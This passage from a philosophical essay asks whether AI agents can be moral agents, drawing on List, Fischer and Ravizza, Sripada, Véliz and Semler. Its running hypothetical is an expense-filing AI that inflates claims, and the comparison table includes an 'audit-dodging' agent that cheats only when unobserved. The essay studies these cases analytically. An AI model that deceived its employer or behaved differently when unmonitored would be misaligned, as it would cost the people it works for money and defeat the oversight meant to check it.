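List can answer that she has changed what she is holding fixed. Given the seed, only one claim is possible, but given the agent's beliefs and goals, both are possible. The engineer can predict the filing, and so can someone who knows only that the agent cares about accuracy, but neither prediction removes the other option. He could add that the slit machine is a poor model of an agent, since we can explain its lights without mentioning goals. This last reply is weaker than it looks, because Wright asks why the micro-level facts should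 matter for the lights but not for a more complicated machine.

The dispute seems to depend on what people mean by "could", which List's theory can't settle by itself. *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities* (2024) proposes a modified version of his position that openly accepts compatibilism, and argues that this avoids recent objections. In any case, Wright's argument gives no reason to treat the expense agent differently from a clerk in a deterministic world, because if physical determinism removes the agent's options, it removes the clerk's too. Connecting the agent to a physically random source would answer Wright's complaint about determinism, but critics could then object that the result was a matter of luck.

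### Consciousness and shifting the blame

Gholami and Hosseini-Sarvari argue in *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that List's conditions describe only functional autonomy, the ability to pursue fixed goals flexibly without human intervention. They reserve "strong free will" for a system that can also revise its ultimate goals in light of its values. They think no current AI system has strong free will, which they believe requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride. In their view, moral responsibility also requires sensitivity to norms and the ability to reflect on reasons.

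Their practical worry is that describing machines as free helps people escape responsibility. A company whose expense agent inflated a claim could say that "the system decided, not us". List can reply that free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient. He also thinks that corporations can meet his three conditions, so a company that accepted his theory would have to admit that it made a choice too. Still, a company that wants to shift the blame may find the phrase "free will" useful, and it is unlikely to explain these qualifications.

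List replies that free will concerns capacities that others can identify from outside, whereas consciousness concerns what it is like to be the system. He sees no contradiction in a being that chooses and controls its actions without experiencing anything. Gholami and Hosseini-Sarvari cite experiments in which people's willingness to attribute free will to robots depended on whether they thought the robots were conscious and had certain emotions. These experiments are good evidence of how people use the term "free will", which is awkward for List because he wants his account to fit common sense. But they don't show that a system without feelings can't choose. Whether moral agency requires consciousness is a further dispute.

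Gholami and Hosseini-Sarvari also object that a goal a developer wrote isn't the system's own. List rejects any requirement that agents control everything that shaped them, since people would fail it too. That seems right, but people can sometimes question and abandon goals that their parents gave them. An expense agent that could only pursue the goal it was given couldn't do this, and List's three conditions don't require the ability to do so.

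One of their criticisms, that List treats macro-level descriptions as convenient summaries without causal force, is mistaken. Under his condition of causal control, higher-level states, such as intentions, are the causes that make the difference to an action.

### Free choice and moral choice

List himself says moral responsibility requires a richer form of agency, including a capacity for moral cognition. He thinks many animals can choose freely but arguably lack this capacity. A fox that leaves a henhouse alone because it smells a dog has alternatives and controls what it does, but it hasn't considered whether it should kill the hens.

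The expense agent could be in the fox's position. Suppose it compares an honest claim with an inflated one and files the honest one because honest claims are approved faster. It has a goal and more than one option, and its goal determines which claim it files. By List's three conditions, it may have chosen freely, but it did not choose the honest claim because the inflated one would deceive its employer.

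## The view that a moral agent must respond to moral reasons

In Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, even a child, because he would lose customers if he cheated them. Kant thinks the shopkeeper does what duty requires, but not because duty requires it, and so earns no moral credit. An AI agent that files honest expense claims because the company approves them faster resembles this shopkeeper.

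The shopkeeper treats his customers fairly while honesty pays, but he might overcharge a tourist who knew nobody in town and would never return. On the stricter position, a moral agent must be able to recognise that overcharging would cheat the tourist, and to charge the fair price for that reason. This ability is called reasons-responsiveness. A shopkeeper who never meets such a tourist may never overcharge anyone and still lack it.

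### Moral worth and accidents

Kant held that a right action has moral worth only if the person does it because it is right. Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), argues instead that a person deserves credit for a right action if she does it for the reasons that make it right, even if she doesn't believe it is right. One of her examples is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes he is wrong to do this because it is stealing. But he has come to see Jim as a person much like himself, and Arpaly thinks he deserves credit for responding to that.

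Julia Markovits, in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010), holds that an action has moral worth if the reasons that motivate the agent are the ones that justify the action. On these accounts, it would be enough for the expense agent to enter 48 euros because 480 would deceive its employer. The agent wouldn't also have to conclude that honesty is a duty.

Philosophers disagree about whether such an action could still be right only by accident. Markovits imagines a fanatical dog lover who risks his life to save strangers but would have abandoned them if his dog had needed him. He did the right thing partly by luck, but she thinks this doesn't make his rescue less worthy. Arpaly gives some weight to what a person would have done in other circumstances, because she gives more credit to people whose moral concern would survive greater obstacles.

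In *Accidentally Doing the Right Thing* (2020), Zoë Johnson King objects that people who respond to the right reasons without realising that they are acting rightly do the right thing only by accident. Suppose a clerk reports fares accurately because he hates misleading his manager, but has never considered whether he owes the firm honesty. On Markovits's view he deserves full credit, but on Johnson King's it is a coincidence that what he hates is also wrong. If she is right, an expense agent that cared only about not deceiving people would earn no moral credit. To earn it, the agent would also need some idea of right action and the aim of acting rightly.

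Moral worth applies only to right actions, so it can't explain why an adult who pads her expenses is still a moral agent. She ignores the moral reason not to pad them, but she could have responded to it. An account of moral agency needs to explain what this ability is.

### Receptivity, reactivity and mechanisms

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, the most influential account of this kind is John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They argue that responsibility requires guidance control, which means steering one's own behaviour in a particular direction, but doesn't require the power to do otherwise. A driver who turns right has guidance control even if, unknown to her, the steering wheel would have jammed if she had tried to turn left.

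Fischer and Ravizza rely on a type of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. Jones is considering whether to do something that Black wants him to do. Black can interfere with Jones's thinking and will do so if Jones seems about to refuse. Jones goes ahead for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones seems responsible although he could not have done otherwise. (Critics reply that he had at least the alternative of making Black intervene.)

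The example is a problem for the view that responsibility requires responding to reasons, because with Black standing by, Jones would have done the same thing whatever reasons he had. Fischer and Ravizza therefore attribute responsiveness to the mechanism, the process that actually leads to the action. Here the mechanism is Jones's ordinary deliberation, which would have responded to other reasons if Black had not intervened. They also require the mechanism to be the agent's own, which depends partly on its history, so a process installed by brainwashing doesn't count.

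Suppose a company adds a filter that blocks inflated expense claims, but its AI agent never submits one. Like Black in Frankfurt's example, the filter guarantees the outcome but plays no part in bringing it about. Whether the agent is reasons-responsive therefore depends on the mechanism that actually produced its honest claims.

A strongly responsive mechanism would recognise every sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it. That is too strict a requirement for moral responsibility, because people still hold ordinary wrongdoers responsible when they ignore sufficient reasons. A weakly responsive mechanism would act on at least one such reason, but this isn't enough for responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza imagine someone who would refuse to buy a basketball ticket for 1,000 dollars but would pay 2,000. She responds to one price, but so erratically that she doesn't seem to understand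 why a high price is a reason not to buy.

Their answer, moderate reasons-responsiveness, sets a stricter standard for recognising reasons (receptivity) than for acting on them (reactivity). The reasons a person recognises must follow an understandable pattern, and some must be moral. For example, someone who thinks 1,000 dollars is too much to pay for something must also think 2,000 is too much. Acting on reasons can be much less consistent. The mechanism that produces a person's action need only react to a sufficient reason in one possible case, because they think a mechanism that can react to one incentive can react to any. A man who cheats on his expenses but would stop if the fine were large enough is evidently able to stop, so his failure to stop for moral reasons is his own fault.

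Several critics reject this difference in standards. Alfred Mele describes a man with such severe agoraphobia that he won't go next door for his daughter's wedding, although he would run outside if his house caught fire. He sees why he should go to the wedding, but it seems harsh to conclude that he could have gone because he would leave the house in a fire. Fischer and Ravizza can reply that the fire would trigger a different mechanism. But they then need a principled way to tell mechanisms apart, or they could dismiss any awkward case this way. Other philosophers, such as Dana Nelkin and Michael McKenna, avoid the problem by attributing responsiveness to the whole agent.

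The requirement of one possible reaction needs care when an agent's policy is stochastic, because even an agent that nearly always inflates claims will occasionally file an honest one. The honest claim counts as a reaction to a moral reason only if that reason helps explain why the agent filed honestly.

### Three agents with the same wrong-action rate

Suppose three expense agents each handle 300,000 taxi claims, and overstating a claim would gain the employee who filed it 20 euros. A hardship fund for sick colleagues pays a third of the claims, and the company's ordinary budget covers another third. A department that has said it accepts rough estimates pays the rest, so overstating those would hardly deceive anyone. The moral reason against overstating is strongest for the hardship fund and weakest for that department. An auditor checks all but one claim in a thousand, and the agents can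 tell which ones she will skip. The skipped claims are spread evenly across the three groups.

The random agent overstates each claim with a probability of 0.1%. The audit-dodging agent overstates every claim the auditor skips and no others. The graded agent ignores the auditor but overstates more often when the moral reason is weaker.

| Agent | Hardship fund | Ordinary budget | Estimates accepted | Total overstated | Total if audits stop |
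|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Audit-dodging | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 300,000 |
| Graded | 3 | 27 | 270 | 300 | 300 |

These are expected numbers, and all three agents have a wrong-action rate of 0.1%. To tell the three apart, an investigator would have to both sort the claims by who pays and stop the audits, because sorting alone doesn't distinguish the random agent from the audit-dodging one, and stopping the audits alone doesn't distinguish the random agent from the graded one.

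Someone who thinks good conduct is enough would rate the three agents equally by their wrong-action rate, but she could still rank them sensibly by other measures. If she weighted each wrong action by its severity, as Hendrycks and colleagues did in their text games, she would prefer the graded agent, because most of its overstatements do little harm. If she also tested the agents without an auditor, she would put the audit-dodging agent last.

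On List's account, the audit-dodging agent may be the one of the three that most clearly makes choices, because its goal of getting employees extra money without detection explains both its honest and its dishonest filings. The random agent's overstatements may depend only on the random draw.

The audit-dodging agent is like Kant's shopkeeper, and its 299,700 honest claims have no moral worth. For Fischer and Ravizza, it could still be a moral agent. They would hold a human cheat responsible if he filed the same claims knowing that he was deceiving his employer. The filings alone don't show whether the agent recognises the moral reason and ignores it, or recognises only the risk of being audited. Evaluators would have to look for an understandable pattern in what it treats as a reason. For example, if it accepts that taking 20 euros from the hardship fund would be wrong, they could check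 whether it also accepts that taking 200 would be wrong. Researchers can put such questions to real language models, though a model may give the right answers and still act differently.

The random agent's honest filings could also have two explanations: it might be responding to the moral reason with a little noise added, or it might just be copying the number on the receipt. One could check by changing what honesty requires. Suppose the department announces that staff should enter 50 euros for any fare between 40 and 50. Entering 50 for a fare of 48 now deceives nobody, so an agent that avoids deception has no reason to resist the new rule. An agent that only copies receipts will still enter 48.

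The graded agent provides the best evidence of responsiveness because its behaviour changes with the strength of the moral reason. But it may be following a cue that accompanies the reason, such as the word "hardship". If it starts overstating claims when the fund drops that word from its name, it was probably responding to the word.

### Probabilities that follow the strength of reasons

The graded agent could respond to a reason even though it draws its actions at random. Under the softmax at a temperature of 1, its three rates of overstatement correspond to differences of about 5.9, 8.2 and 10.4 between the honest and dishonest scores. Adding 2.3 to the difference divides the odds of overstating by about ten. If the hardship fund's claims have the largest difference because the model represents the loss to sick colleagues as a weightier reason, then the low probability is itself a response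 to that reason, and the random draw only adds noise to it.

Responsiveness and reliability can therefore each occur without the other. The audit-dodging agent is reliable but doesn't act on the moral reason. If an operator raises the graded agent's temperature to 2, the agent overstates about 0.5% of claims to the hardship fund, 1.6% of ordinary claims and 5% of claims where estimates are acceptable. That is a much worse record, but the agent is still most honest where honesty matters most. At a temperature of zero it never overstates a claim, so its behaviour no longer shows the differences in its scores.

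Whether the agent responds to moral reasons depends on whether the scores represent reasons. Training that rewards honest filings could produce the same scores without any representation of who would lose money. Knoks and Slavkovik's doubts about treating numbers as reasons also apply to these scores. In their example, someone breaks a dinner promise to save a drowning child. The promise is outweighed but still explains why an apology is due. An agent that kept only the difference between two scores would know what to do but would have no record of the reason to apologise. Their worry is about rewards, though, and a language model might keep track of the promise elsewhere, such as in its working notes.

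### The argument from autonomous weapons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, deny that machines can respond to moral reasons. They make two objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that these weapons would make moral mistakes, because moral judgement can't be reduced to a set of rules for a computer to follow. The second is that even a weapon that always picked the same targets as a conscientious soldier wouldn't act for the right reasons, because it can't act for reasons at all.

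To support this, they consider what it takes to treat something as a reason. T. M. Scanlon holds that it takes a belief-like attitude about what counts in favour of an action. Mark Schroeder holds that the consideration has to strike the agent as salient, so that the agent keeps thinking about it when considering the action. Purves and colleagues think artificial intelligence can have neither attitude. They add that their objection fits Markovits's theory, since it implies that these weapons can't perform morally worthy actions.

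Purves and colleagues argue that a weapon's inability to respond to moral reasons matters even if it attacks the same targets a soldier would. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier who follows the laws of war but can't appreciate moral reasons. Armies may fail to screen out a few such people, but a policy of recruiting them to fight a country's wars seems wrong, and deploying autonomous weapons would be a similar policy. Purves and colleagues accept that this objection could be outweighed if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

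*Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply in the journal *Res Publica*, disputes their argument, and *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) criticizes the comparison with soldiers. Real soldiers are likely, but not certain, to act for the right reasons, and some act out of hatred or revenge. An autonomous weapon that can't act for any reason can't act for a bad one, so it may be morally preferable to ordinary troops. On this view, only an idealized army would be better. This is a strong argument about weapons policy, but it accepts that the weapon doesn't act for reasons, so it doesn't support the view that the weapon is a moral agent.

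The claim that machines lack the relevant attitudes is harder to assess now than it was in 2015. Purves and colleagues had in mind specialized weapons that couldn't hold a conversation. A language model can write that a strike would kill bystanders, return to this several times in its notes, and change its plan. It is unclear whether this amounts to having a belief-like attitude, and List faced the same question about beliefs and desires. Extending the argument to language models requires either evidence about how they work or a general reason why no computer could have such attitudes.

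Two of the three philosophers, Jenkins and Purves, later argued in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (2016) that a machine without consciousness may lack capacities that people need for moral decisions, such as empathy. A conscious machine might avoid this problem, but it could have moral standing, which would make it unclear whether it is permissible to create it to do people's bidding. Either way, they expect serious difficulty in programming machines to make moral decisions reliably.

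The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues on engineering grounds that military robots will make mistakes, so useful ones must interpret human blame correctly and adjust their behavior. This would give designers a practical reason to build machines that learn from moral criticism, whether or not the machines could ever deserve blame.

### Teaching an agent reasons by correcting it

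*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design of this sort. It combines an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent with a shield that reasons about morally relevant facts to decide which actions to remove. In the paper's example, a small grid world, the agent has to carry a package across a narrow bridge between two shores as quickly as possible. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent walks into someone on the bridge, it pushes that person in.

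The shield uses a logic by the philosopher John Horty, in which a reason is the "if" part of a rule that allows exceptions:

- If someone is on the bridge, wait.
- If someone is drowning, rescue them.

A rule is triggered when its fact is present. If two triggered rules conflict, the one with higher priority defeats the other. When someone is in the water and nobody is on the bridge, only the rescue rule is triggered. When there are people in both places, the agent follows both rules if it can. If the only route to the drowning person is across the occupied bridge, it can't follow both, so it follows the one with higher priority. If neither has priority, the agent picks one at random so that it can still act. If it picks the waiting rule, the shield blocks the step onto the bridge and allows any other action.

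The agent starts with no rules and learns them from a moral judge, which can be a person or another program. Suppose the agent walks past someone who is drowning. The judge reports the duty the agent violated, which was to rescue the person, and the reason for that duty, which was that the person was drowning. The agent adds this as a rule. Later, it faces the conflict at the bridge, picks the waiting rule at random, and receives the same correction. It already has the rescue rule, so it ranks that rule above the waiting rule and will attempt the rescue the next time the conflict arises.

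This differs from learning through rewards because the correction includes a reason, which the agent can later cite to justify what it did. Baum and colleagues distinguish actions justified by the reasons the agent has from actions justified by the reasons there actually are. If a judge taught the expense agent that employees deserve a little extra on every fare, its inflated claims would be justified only by the reasons it has.

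In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built and tested a version of the design that separates moral constraints from moral goals. When the agent's duty is to avoid pushing people, the shield removes risky moves and the agent carries on with its delivery. When its duty is to rescue someone, a separately trained network takes over until the person is rescued. The judge taught the agent to put rescue first, which was defensible because Dargasz assumed that the judge couldn't tell how long a drowning person would survive or how likely a collision was to push someone in.

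She compared this agent with one trained on a combined reward for deliveries, rescues and not pushing people. The moral rewards had enough weight to make the best policy a moral one.

| Result in 1,000 test episodes | Reason-based agent | Reward-trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

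All 44 pushes came in episodes where the two duties conflicted, so they followed from the ranking the judge had taught. The reward-trained agent did better because it had learned that it could let the person on the bridge take another step, which delayed the rescue slightly, and still save the drowning person. It had also learned where someone would fall in, and it often went there in advance. The reason-based agent frequently finished its delivery before anyone fell.

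This result counts against the idea that explicit rules make an agent more responsive to reasons. An agent that still has time to save the drowning person has an excellent reason not to push someone else into the water. The reward-trained agent's behaviour reflected this reason, although the agent had no explicit rule about it and couldn't have cited it. The reason-based agent could cite its reasons, but its rules didn't account for this one. However, Dargasz tested both agents in one simple environment whose regularities the reward-trained agent could learn. Its habit of waiting at a particular spot would be less useful elsewhere.

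### Whether obeying a shield is acting for a reason

The reason-based agent arguably rescues people because they are drowning. It continues its delivery unless someone is drowning, which triggers its rescue rule and makes it turn back in a wide range of situations. The fact that they are drowning also justifies the rescue, so Markovits's two kinds of reason seem to match. But her theory concerns what motivates an agent, and Dargasz accepts that artificial agents lack motives in the human sense. Dargasz argues only that they can be competent and consistent enough to trust.

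The case is weaker when the shield merely blocks an action. If accounting software rejects every inflated claim, a clerk who keeps trying to submit them hasn't become honest. Something similar happened in one of Dargasz's tests, where a person permanently blocked one of two bridges. She first trained the delivery network without the shield, so it learned to take the shorter route over the blocked bridge. When she switched the shield on, the agent kept trying to step onto that bridge and delivered no packages in 1,000 episodes. After she retrained it with the shield on, it used the other bridge and delivered all 1,000 packages without pushing anyone.

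In the failed test, the shield detected someone on the bridge, but the part that chose the route didn't use this information. One could reply that the agent is the whole system and that people's minds are divided too. *Encapsulated Failures* (Jenkin, 2025) discusses cases in which information in one part of the mind doesn't reach another. You may know that a friend is frowning because of a headache, yet glance at her and automatically believe she is angry. Jenkin thinks you still have a reason not to believe this, because you can use what you know about the headache elsewhere in your thinking or actions. She thinks your mistake is irrational, but less so because of how the mind is built. Her argument is about beliefs, but it suggests that a divided system can have reasons, provided it can use them.

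The reason-based agent can do very little with its reasons. It can rule out an action or start a rescue, but it can't warn the person on the bridge or work out that a burning house also calls for a rescue. Fischer and Ravizza also require an agent to recognize how reasons fit together, and this agent's rules don't capture that. If a version for expense claims had separate rules for 20-euro and 200-euro overstatements, it could learn that the smaller one is wrong and still permit the larger one, much like the person who would pay 2,000 dollars for a ticket but not 1,000. Dargasz allows designers to supply the connections between reasons as background knowledge, but then the designers, rather than the agent, have shown understanding.

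The reason-based agent also has no way to assess the corrections it learns from. Children learn many of their moral reasons from being corrected too, but they eventually ask why a rule holds and sometimes decide that it doesn't. The agent adds whatever rule the judge gives it and ranks that rule above the ones it was following, even when the judge is wrong.

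## The views that no such system is a moral agent

A better design might let Dargasz's agent question what its judge teaches it. But some critics think that every system trained by reinforcement lacks something a moral agent needs, and that reducing how often it acts wrongly makes it safer without supplying what is missing. They disagree about what that is, and their candidates include the ability to revise its basic aims, the capacity to feel, and goals of its own.

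### A reward that learning cannot revise

In his 2026 talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada, a University of Michigan researcher in philosophy and psychiatry, argues that reinforcement learning agents can't be morally responsible for what they do. His argument starts from how these agents learn. Someone has to specify the reward function before learning begins. The agent then learns values, which are predictions of how much total reward each action will lead to, and its policy comes to favour the actions with the highest values. Experience changes the values and the policy but not the reward function.

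Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching cheese and nothing for reaching grapes. It might go to the grapes by accident, or because it wrongly predicts that they lead to cheese. But Sripada claims that it can't choose the grapes "knowingly and competently". An agent acts knowingly if its value predictions are accurate, and competently if it makes no mistakes in acting on them, so an agent that does both will always choose the cheese.

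The same applies to an expense agent that gets a reward of 10 for an inflated claim and nothing for an honest one. It will make an honest claim only through ignorance or error. It can't learn from experience that honesty is better either, because the same reward function scores its experience. Sripada thinks this is true of machine learning in general. A learning algorithm adjusts a model's parameters to improve its performance on some objective. The objective determines what counts as an improvement, so the algorithm can't learn the objective itself.

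Sripada concludes that an agent with a bad reward function is not responsible for its bad actions, and he calls the general position "RL incompatibilism". The position resembles two well-known arguments that nobody is responsible for anything. Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument says that if determinism is true, our actions follow from the laws of nature and the distant past, which we don't control. Galen Strawson's Basic Argument says that to be responsible for an action, you would have to be responsible for the desires and principles that led to it. Sripada wants to avoid both premises, so his argument doesn't depend on determinism and identifies a particular component of the agent as the problem.

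### Scale, learned rewards and moral reasoning

Sripada also applies his argument to agents more sophisticated than one in a toy world with two foods. He accepts that a complex reinforcement-learning agent can deliberate, plan and control its impulses, but these abilities help it find rewarded actions and don't give it a reason to prefer unrewarded ones. An expense agent that could read tax law and plan months ahead would use these abilities to find cleverer ways to inflate claims. He says adding randomness only makes the agent less predictable.

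Another suggestion is to let the agent learn its reward function. It could try out several candidates, including one that rewards inflated claims and another that rewards honest ones, and keep whichever works best. But a higher-order reward function that somebody specified in advance has to determine what "best" means. If that function rewards whatever gets employees the most money, the agent can't knowingly and competently adopt the reward function for honesty when honesty pays less. Adding a third level to choose the second would raise the same problem.

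A more promising idea is to reward the agent for doing "whatever morality requires" and leave it to work out what that is. Abel and colleagues made a similar proposal, treating the correct ethical standard as a hidden fact for the agent to discover. Sripada imagines such an agent starting with the principle that it may deceive people to advance its own interests. It asks, as Kant would, whether it could rationally will this principle as a universal law. It finds that it couldn't, so it replaces the principle with one that forbids such deception.

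This agent seems able to correct itself. In reply, Sripada describes a "devilish" agent that is equally good at moral reasoning but is rewarded for doing whatever serves its selfish interests. It can reach the same conclusion about deception, but that won't motivate it. Whether moral reasoning changes what an agent does therefore depends on what the agent is rewarded for, which it didn't choose.

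The devilish agent is a difficult case for Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that a mechanism that can react to one incentive can react to any. This agent would stop deceiving people if the fine were large enough, so on their account it could also have stopped for moral reasons. Sripada's description suggests that it couldn't have, because the fine affects the selfish interests that its reward function counts, and the wrongness of deception doesn't. The agent rewarded for doing what morality requires, however, recognises moral reasons and acts on them, so it meets the condition for reasons-responsiveness. A defender of the reasons-responsiveness view could accept everything Sripada says about the devilish agent and still count this agent as a moral agent.

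Sripada also discusses an analogy with Bayesian learning, in which people revise their credences, or degrees of belief, in light of evidence. Suppose two people, one 1% confident in a hypothesis and the other 99% confident, see ten independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The evidence multiplies each person's odds by 3^10, or 59,049. The doubter's odds go from 99 to 1 against to about 596 to 1 in favour, a credence of 99.8%, and the believer's credence rises even closer to 100%. Neither person chose a starting point, but provided it was not exactly 0% or 100%, enough evidence brings their credences close together. Perhaps enough experience could likewise bring agents with different rewards to the correct aims.

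He replies that the analogy compares the wrong parts. A Bayesian learner changes its credences, so these correspond to an agent's values and policy.

| | Reinforcement learning | Bayesian learning |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Reward function | Expected accuracy, measured by a scoring rule |
| Changed by learning | Values and policy | Credences |

The Brier score is one such scoring rule. It is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, and lower is better. Suppose an employer pays a forecaster for a high Brier score instead of a low one. If she knows there is a 90% chance of rain, she does best by announcing a 0% chance. Better evidence about the weather will only help her mislead people more effectively. Two expense agents with opposite rewards would also behave more and more differently as they learned. Both might start by inflating half their claims, and end up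 with one inflating 0.1% of them and the other 99.9%.

### Whether the reward is the agent's goal

These replies all depend on the assumption that the reward function represents what the agent is trying to achieve. But the reward function may only be the cause of whatever goals the agent acquires. In a method such as REINFORCE, training uses the reward to make some actions more probable. The finished policy takes in a receipt and produces a claim. It need not represent the reward, and once training ends, the agent may never receive another one. Natural selection is a rough parallel. It favoured people who left more descendants, but people who understand this still use contraception.

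The original expense agent, which lost 10 for every inflated claim, would have filed the same honest claims during training whether its goal was to report fares accurately, to copy receipts, or to satisfy the auditor. If it acquired the goal of accuracy and the company then announced a new reward of 10 for every inflated claim, the agent could predict exactly which claims would earn more and still file accurate ones. Doing so would go against the new reward function, but it would not be a mistake by the standard of the agent's own goal.

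Further training might eventually remove the goal of accuracy, but this could take a long time because training pushes against that goal only weakly, on average, while the agent hardly ever inflates a claim. Sripada's argument is most convincing for an agent that has learned long enough, in enough situations, to approach the best policy for its reward. Developers stop training real systems long before the systems have encountered every situation.

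Sripada could apply his argument to the learned goal instead. An agent that aims at accuracy can't knowingly and competently aim at anything else, and it didn't choose this aim. But this version loses two of the original's advantages. Learning changes the model's parameters, where a learned goal is stored, so the goal isn't fixed as the reward function was. And if the objection is that the agent isn't responsible for having the goal, the argument relies on much the same premise as Strawson's.

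This objection shows that the argument needs evidence about what a particular system learned, beyond the fact that it was trained with reinforcement learning. It doesn't show that any existing system has goals that differ from its reward, and researchers can't yet reliably read a model's goals from its parameters.

The argument also extends to people if they learn in the same way. Sripada points out that researchers have used reinforcement learning to model human purchases, bodily movements, attention and deliberation. He has elsewhere defended the idea that people are reinforcement-learning agents, whose reward function is specified by biology, but here he treats it as an open empirical question. If they are, the argument implies that a clerk who pads his expenses is no more responsible than a program that does so. Anyone who finds this unbelievable has to reject either a step in the argument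 or the idea that people learn this way.

Human rewards are more flexible than the cheese example suggests. Nobody is born caring about the Detroit Lions, an American football team. On Sripada's account, a child may enjoy watching athletic feats and spending time with his father and friends, and the team itself becomes rewarding through these experiences. Biology fixes the basis on which people form such attachments. A clerk could come to care about honesty in a similar way. Sripada would say that the clerk chose neither this basis nor the people around him, but the basis allows a far wider range of attachments than a rule that cheese is worth 10 and grapes nothing. A developer might build a system with an equally flexible basis.

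### Moral zombies

A system could have excellent aims and still feel nothing when it pursues them. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one, but has no conscious experience. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) applies this idea to ethics. A moral zombie would donate to charity or betray people just as humans do, but without feeling pain, pleasure, empathy or guilt. She argues that it would not be a moral agent, and that algorithms resemble moral zombies in the functions they share with people.

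She is arguing partly against Floridi and Sanders's "mind-less morality". She agrees that something without a mind can do good or harm, as a hurricane can, but she thinks a moral agent must be sentient, by which she means able to feel at least pleasure and pain.

Véliz's main reason is that understanding a harm requires some experience of being harmed. Suppose you ask a moral zombie to stop standing on your foot because it hurts, and it moves. Véliz doubts that it moved for the reason you gave if it has never felt pain. Similarly, a robot might carry a stranger's shopping because it has instructions to help people with heavy loads. The stranger's aching arms are not a reason for the robot, because it doesn't know what aching arms feel like and has no desire to relieve them.

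Véliz thinks a moral agent needs some experience to start from, but needn't have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, and someone who has never been poor can extrapolate from other suffering to see why extreme poverty is terrible. A system without any experience could have a list of "values" with a numerical weight for each, but in her view it wouldn't value anything, and so couldn't act for moral reasons. This is partly David Hume's idea that people need feelings as well as beliefs to move them to act morally.

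Himma (2009), in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, starts from what he takes to be the standard account, that a moral agent must be able to choose its actions freely and to know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong includes having concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic principles, noticing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly to clear cases. He thinks all of this presupposes consciousness, though the account doesn't mention it. A moral agent is accountable for what it does, and it seems irrational to praise or punish something that can't feel pride or shame.

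On both views, an expense agent that never inflated a claim would be no closer to moral agency than one that inflated half of them. But Véliz expects systems that don't feel to make particular kinds of mistake, because they follow proxies for what matters. A programmer who wants a robot to avoid making people suffer might tell it not to make them cry. The robot would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but the robot would go wrong in some other case.

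This description fit the systems people had in mind in 2021 better than it fits current language models. Véliz wrote that people can't persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons and can only program it differently. Now a user can tell a language model that a proposed joke would hurt a grieving colleague, and the model will often write a different one. The model may have responded to the colleague's grief or only to a familiar pattern in the text, but the programmer didn't have to list the exception. The prediction about mistakes also can't apply to a true moral zombie, which by definition behaves just as a person would, so the case against its being a moral agent depends entirely on the claim that it doesn't value anything.

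### Understanding harm without feeling it

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, gives the most detailed reply. She imagines that philosophers and computer scientists try to build a robot that is a moral agent, using any future technology they like, but cannot make it conscious. She argues that the robot would still have every ability a moral agent needs.

Semler's robot needs beliefs, desires and intentions in order to act. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything in particular, and neither does wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard. Many philosophers define these states by what they do, for example by how a desire combines with a belief to produce an action. The robot also needs moral concepts, including the concept of pain. It can't know what pain feels like, but it can know that people in pain want the pain to stop, how pain affects what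 they do, and that causing it is usually wrong. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations and how to fulfil them.

The robot then has to respond to moral reasons. Suppose a shortcut home would injure a bystander. The robot can learn this from a description, count it against taking the shortcut, and go the long way. People often feel moved by such a reason, but Semler argues that the feeling is only one way of being guided by it. People sometimes reason their way to the right action even when they feel inclined to do otherwise.

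Moral understanding is the hardest part to reproduce. Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's list of abilities, which says that someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar but different case. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling. One could test an expense agent for them by asking it why overstating a fare is wrong and whether the same explanation covers a colleague who backdates a receipt.

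Véliz would answer that the agent could pass such a test without grasping why any of it matters. Semler challenges this by considering how people understand experiences they haven't had. Someone who has felt ordinary sadness might annoy a depressed friend by claiming to know what depression is like. A man can understand why it matters how women are treated at work without having been a woman at work. And people can see that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they can't imagine what being an octopus is like. In these cases, she argues, understanding depends more on knowing about the other's situation than on extrapolating from one's own feelings.

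But as Semler acknowledges, everybody in her examples has felt something. They know what it is for an experience to be bad, even if they can't imagine the victim's. The examples therefore show what Véliz had already accepted, that moral understanding doesn't require the same experience as the victim's, but they don't show that it requires no experience at all. Semler admits that her claim is partly speculative, because nobody has met a being that understands morality without being conscious. She thinks her opponents have to explain why a small amount of feeling would make such a difference.

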